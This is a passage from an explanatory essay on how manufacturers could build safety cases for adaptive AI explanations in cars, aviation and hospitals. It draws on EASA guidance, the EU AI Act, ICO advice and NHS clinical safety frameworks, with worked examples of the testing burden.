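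For the remote operator's display, the main claim might be that operators can safely decide within 20 seconds whether a stopped car may drive on. Engineers would divide it into smaller claims: the picture is live and comes from the right car, the outline surrounds whatever the network detected, and operators in realistic tests almost never release a car into danger. The safety case also has to state its assumptions. If the tests assumed a queue of ten cars, they are weak evidence about a night when fifty cars stop at once.

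How much evidence the manufacturer needs depends on how far safety relies on the explanation. If the passenger is safe whatever the car tells them, the manufacturer only has to show that the message does no harm. If the operator's decision is the last barrier before the car hits someone, the display is a safety component. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its unverified outputs for safety, but may not need it if somebody independently verifies all its outputs.

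### Why a changing explanation is harder to defend

Take an adaptive display with 36 versions, as in the earlier example. Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a message misleads people in fewer than one situation in 1,000. If the trials produce no failures at all, the number needed, *n*, is the smallest for which

(1 − 0.001)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

which is about 3,000. Testing all 36 versions to that standard takes 108,000 trials.

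The manufacturer could instead test the system as a whole, letting it choose versions of the explanation as it would in use. Then 3,000 faultless trials would be enough to test the average failure rate, but the average could look acceptable even if one version is dangerous. A version that appears in 1% of situations could mislead people 10% of the time and still add only one failure per 1,000 situations. No company is likely to run the 108,000 human trials needed to test every version separately. The manufacturer would therefore have to argue that some versions, such as the spoken and written forms of one sentence, are similar enough to share evidence, which is easier when there are fewer versions.

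The software that chooses the version can also fail. Suppose, again with invented figures, that operators with a fixed display wrongly release 1% of the cars that should stay put. An adaptive display picks an unsuitable version in 2% of cases, and operators then wrongly release 20%. If it brings no benefit in the other 98%, the overall error rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%

To match the fixed display, the adaptive one would have to cut operators' error rate whenever it chooses well from 1% to about 0.61%, a reduction of almost 40%.

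The calculation also assumes that bad choices are spread evenly. Suppose the display shortens its messages when the queue is long. A flooded district could stop dozens of cars at once, and operators would then get the least information about the stops where driving on is most dangerous. A fixed display can also fail, for instance by freezing, but its errors can't cluster in this way because it doesn't choose what to show.

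### The aviation regulator's objectives

In 2024, EASA set out what it expects of explanations in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The paper is non-binding guidance that covers AI that assists a person (EASA's Level 1) and AI that shares tasks with a person under that person's full oversight (Level 2).

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An accurate explanation that reaches a pilot too late to use would therefore not meet the definition.

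The paper then distinguishes two audiences. Developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators need detailed insight into how the system works, which EASA calls development and post-operations explainability. Pilots, controllers and other end users need operational explainability, meaning explanations suited to their work. A single explanation therefore can't serve both audiences, though investigators and developers would share much of the same evidence.

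For developers and investigators, companies should list who needs explanations and choose suitable methods. They should also monitor whether the system's inputs and outputs stay within the tested limits, and record enough data to reconstruct what it did. The data should cover the system's interactions with the end user, including voice communications or images of the workstation if necessary. For an adaptive display, it would have to include the version each person saw.

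The main objectives for operational explainability are as follows.

| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Give users an explanation from which they can judge whether the decision is appropriate |
| Level of abstraction | Set the amount of detail by the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their general trust in the system |
| Timing | Define when the explanation is available, given the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on operations |
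| Detail on request | Let users ask for an explanation, or for more of one |
| Validity | Ensure that the specified explanation is valid for each output relevant to the task |

The relevance test is hard to pass. The short text in the Alicante tower would probably fail it on its own because it leaves out why the order changed, but the steps and data behind the text might pass. EASA suggests that explanations could include the goal of an action, the circumstances the system considered, the sources of its data, and any trade-off it made, such as between cost and risk.

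EASA accepts three ways of setting how detailed an explanation is. The designer can set a default, users can set their own level in advance, or the system can adapt the level to its surroundings at run time, within limits fixed during design. A car that switches between two tested messages could stay within such limits, but a language model that writes a new message for each passenger would be very hard to keep within them.

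EASA accepts that users who trust a system may need less detail than those who don't. That is reasonable for a well-informed pilot but risky as a rule for software. People who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss its errors, and software that applied this rule would show them less detail.

EASA gives conflicting advice on urgency. It says in one passage that users need concise explanations in time-critical situations, but in another that a real-time explanation brings no benefit when time is critical and can come afterwards. Both can be right if "time-critical" covers everything from a few seconds to a few minutes, in which case the company has to decide where to draw the line between the two cases and defend that decision. EASA also counts training as a form of explanation, because users who have learned how a system works can interpret its actions for themselves. Those who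 favour giving no explanation at the moment of decision propose something similar.

Validity has the least support of the five. EASA suggests no way to meet the objective, even though current methods can produce several different explanations of the same decision. The word "specified" also implies that someone has defined the explanation before the system runs.

The human-factors objectives, which EASA wrote mainly for AI that shares tasks with people, allow more adaptation. They cover systems that automatically switch between speech, text and touch according to the user's workload, fatigue or preferences. For example, if a pilot is speaking to air traffic control, the AI should show its message instead of saying it. This requires only a sensor that detects whether the radio is in use, and such a sensor is much easier to defend than an estimate of mental load. EASA also wants the system to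 propose such a change at first and the user to be able to override it.

Another objective is that if a user's reply or action suggests they have misunderstood a spoken message, the system should repeat it with more emphasis, add context or ask a question. Because the system is responding to something the user said or did, an assessor can make the same mistake on purpose and check whether the system corrects it.

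Overall, Issue 2 favours formats fixed at design time with further detail on request. It permits bounded adaptation and, in urgent moments, silence.

### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 law that sets requirements for high-risk AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA considers the main change to be a single framework for all aviation sectors, which includes explainability and bases the required assurance on a system's authority and its effect on safety.

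Common specifications would matter most for air traffic control. Large aeroplanes already have a certification rule on designing flight decks to prevent crew errors, but according to Issue 2, the European regulation on air traffic services has no human-factors requirements for equipment design. The specifications would provide such requirements for controllers' displays. Companies would also have to show compliance with objectives they now use for orientation, which favours explanations that an assessor can examine in full before approval.

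The specifications do not yet apply. EASA's consultation list shows that comments on the first proposal closed on 10 March 2026. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the second proposal as still to come, and EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first.

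In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which adds Level 3 (advanced automation), where the person may be remote or absent. A remote operator supervising thirty cars is like the person in one of Issue 2's Level 3 examples, who manages several drones and intervenes only when necessary. Issue 2 anticipated that such a person would need enough explanation to override the system, and that a system with no end user would need no operational explanations.

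### The EU AI Act

The AI Act contains three provisions on explanation. Two concern the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system) and the people it puts in charge of the system. The third concerns people affected by its decisions.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their outputs and use them appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and any known circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to explain its outputs. A hospital would therefore receive most of this information before it used the system on a patient.

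Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. An explanation that mainly persuades a nurse to agree with the system would work against this requirement, even if it were clear.

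Neither article requires a provider to explain every output as it appears. A provider whose system gives no explanation at the moment of decision could comply through thorough instructions, training and a reliable way to override the system. The phrase "context of use" in Article 14 could support adapting explanations to the situation, but it also fits a format designed in advance for each role.

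Article 86 gives people a right to ask the deployer for an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient refused an intensive-care bed might have this right, because the listed uses include emergency triage. The explanation is given on request after the decision, so it need not interrupt the nurse. It must make sense to the patient, so a table of SHAP values would not be enough.

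The driver who hit the braking car cannot rely on Article 86, because cars, like aircraft, fall under their own safety legislation. The Act applies Articles 13 and 14 to them only indirectly, by requiring the EU to take the requirements in those articles into account when it writes the rules for each sector. NPA 2025-07 proposes such rules for aviation.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the text as adopted, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2026 to uses the Act lists, such as triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed amendments that would postpone these requirements, so providers should check the current text before relying on the original dates.

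### The UK's contextual factors

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives more specific advice on choosing what to explain. Its guidance concerns decisions about people, so it suits the hospital better than the car. Drawing on research with members of the public, ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five things that affect which explanation is useful:

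- Domain: the sector, and what people there expect. In safety-critical settings, they will want to know how safe the system is and how well it performs.
- Impact: how severely the decision affects the person and society.
- Data: whether the inputs are social or biological, and whether the person can change them. A loan applicant can alter their spending, but a patient cannot alter their genes.
- Urgency: how soon someone must act.
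- Audience: what the recipients know, and whether any of them need adjustments such as a different format.

For urgent decisions, the ICO would prioritise the consequences for the person and evidence that the system is safe, rather than the reasoning behind the output. A patient in an emergency would learn what will happen next and could ask about the reasons later. This partly supports the case against explaining an AI's reasoning at the moment of decision.

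Organisations can assess all five factors before they use a system. The ICO also advises them to accommodate the most vulnerable recipients, with plain language and visual aids where possible. This suggests writing one version that almost everyone in a group can follow, instead of a different version for each person. An adaptive system could also accommodate vulnerable recipients, but it would first have to identify them and would probably miss some.

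### Building explanation into safety work

Explanations can also serve as evidence in the safety case. In SAFEXPLAIN, a European project with applications in cars, rail and space, engineers build explanation methods into the development of a deep-learning system from the start. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls this "explainability by design". It is meant to help show that the system complies with functional safety standards, which address harm from malfunctions. The project designs an overall safety process and software architecture for AI, then tailors the AI components to fit them.

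If heat maps revealed before release that a car's automatic braking system mistakes cardboard figures for people, engineers could add a distance sensor to tell the two apart. Passengers would benefit from the sensor without ever seeing the heat maps. Even people who oppose using explanations during urgent work could accept this use. Engineers would still need separate evidence that the sensor works, because a heat map can only show where a problem might be.

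Two standards from England's National Health Service (NHS) require the makers and users of health software to keep a hazard log and a clinical safety case, but neither defines what AI developers should show about how a model reaches its outputs. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes an Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework, which adds explanations to the existing documents at five points.

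| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which inputs influence the model overall, and signs of bias | Hazard log |
| Validation and verification | Whether reasons in individual cases match clinical expectations | Risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
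| Risk control | Links from the findings to the remaining risks | Clinical safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Whether explanations change over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP values across many patients showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers entered this in the hazard log because the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. They then added data and retrained the model. Afterward, the SHAP values looked more balanced, and LIME explanations of single cases matched what doctors would expect. Clinicians then reviewed contrasting cases on a dashboard.

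The first step is the most convincing because it turns a pattern in the explanations into a specific danger that developers can test for. The second is weaker because, if breathing rate and lactate tend to rise together, a model can give one of them little weight and still detect sepsis well. Balanced SHAP values do not show that the retrained model misses fewer patients. To show that, the developers would have to compare the number of missed cases among people with unusual symptoms before and after retraining.

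Monitoring has a similar difficulty. In the earlier example, a lactate of 3 added 0.20 to the risk score when the ward average was 1. If the ward begins to take sicker patients and the average rises to 2, the same lactate adds only 0.10. A hospital that updates its background data every month would see lactate's apparent influence halve, although nobody had changed the model. It should keep one set of background data fixed for monitoring and investigate any change in the explanations.

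Gigiu recognises that SHAP and LIME can be unstable, recommends reporting how stable they are, and treats explanations as supporting evidence alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. Gigiu's framework has not yet been tried in live NHS work. It uses tiers fixed by role, with simple explanations for clinicians, detailed records for safety officers and technical diagnostics for developers. Gigiu also suggests adaptive dashboards to avoid overloading clinicians, but the framework has no checkpoint to verify that a dashboard has adapted correctly.

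### When a general-purpose model writes the explanation

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment. A general-purpose language model has neither, because its developers built it for almost any task. In *What’s Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) argue that developing such models can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are limited to specific contexts. Their examples of current uses include clinical chat assistants and real-time explanations of automated driving decisions, so the problem directly affects adaptive explainers.

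Researchers have built on the BIG Argument, a template for AI safety cases from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, and considered what companies need when they integrate a model whose supplier keeps its internal workings secret. The supplier has some of the relevant facts, while others concern how the company uses the model.

Suppose a car manufacturer uses a supplier's language model to phrase its messages and completes 3,000 faultless trials. The supplier then updates the model. The trials were evidence about the old version, and the manufacturer may not know what has changed. It could insist on a frozen version, but it still couldn't examine every sentence the model might write.

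The manufacturer can recover a stated context by restricting the model to choosing among approved messages, so its worst possible error is choosing the wrong one. Testers can deliberately present people with each wrong choice to find out which are dangerous, without knowing how the model works. The model loses some flexibility, but the manufacturer can again describe everything the passenger might hear.

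### What an adaptive explainer would have to show

None of these rules forbids adaptation, and most leave room for it. A manufacturer that wanted approval for an adaptive display on which safety depends would have to show that the safeguards already described work: messages that agree with the record of the decision, a timely return to the standard message when sensors fail, and a log that includes withheld messages. It would also need the comparison with the best fixed format, and at least the following evidence:

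- A complete description of the messages the system can give.
- The error rate of its estimates about people, measured in the situations where an error matters most and not only on average.
- Trials in which people receive the wrong version on purpose, to show how much harm a bad choice does.
- A rule for which of these tests to repeat after an update.

Evidence on how well the software estimates people's needs is probably the hardest to collect before release. A manufacturer could gather some of it by running the adaptive software in the background. Passengers would get the fixed message while the software recorded what it would have told them, and researchers could ask some of them after the ride what they had noticed. This would show how often the software would have withheld something a passenger needed, without exposing anyone to the omission. It would not show how passengers would react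 to the adapted messages, so controlled trials would still have to follow.

A manufacturer could begin with adaptations that do little harm when they are wrong, such as delaying news of a later arrival time, and keep warnings and instructions fixed. Because a passenger who misses a late-arrival message loses only a few minutes' notice, experience with those messages would not justify shortening a warning about ice. The safety case for that change would need its own evidence.
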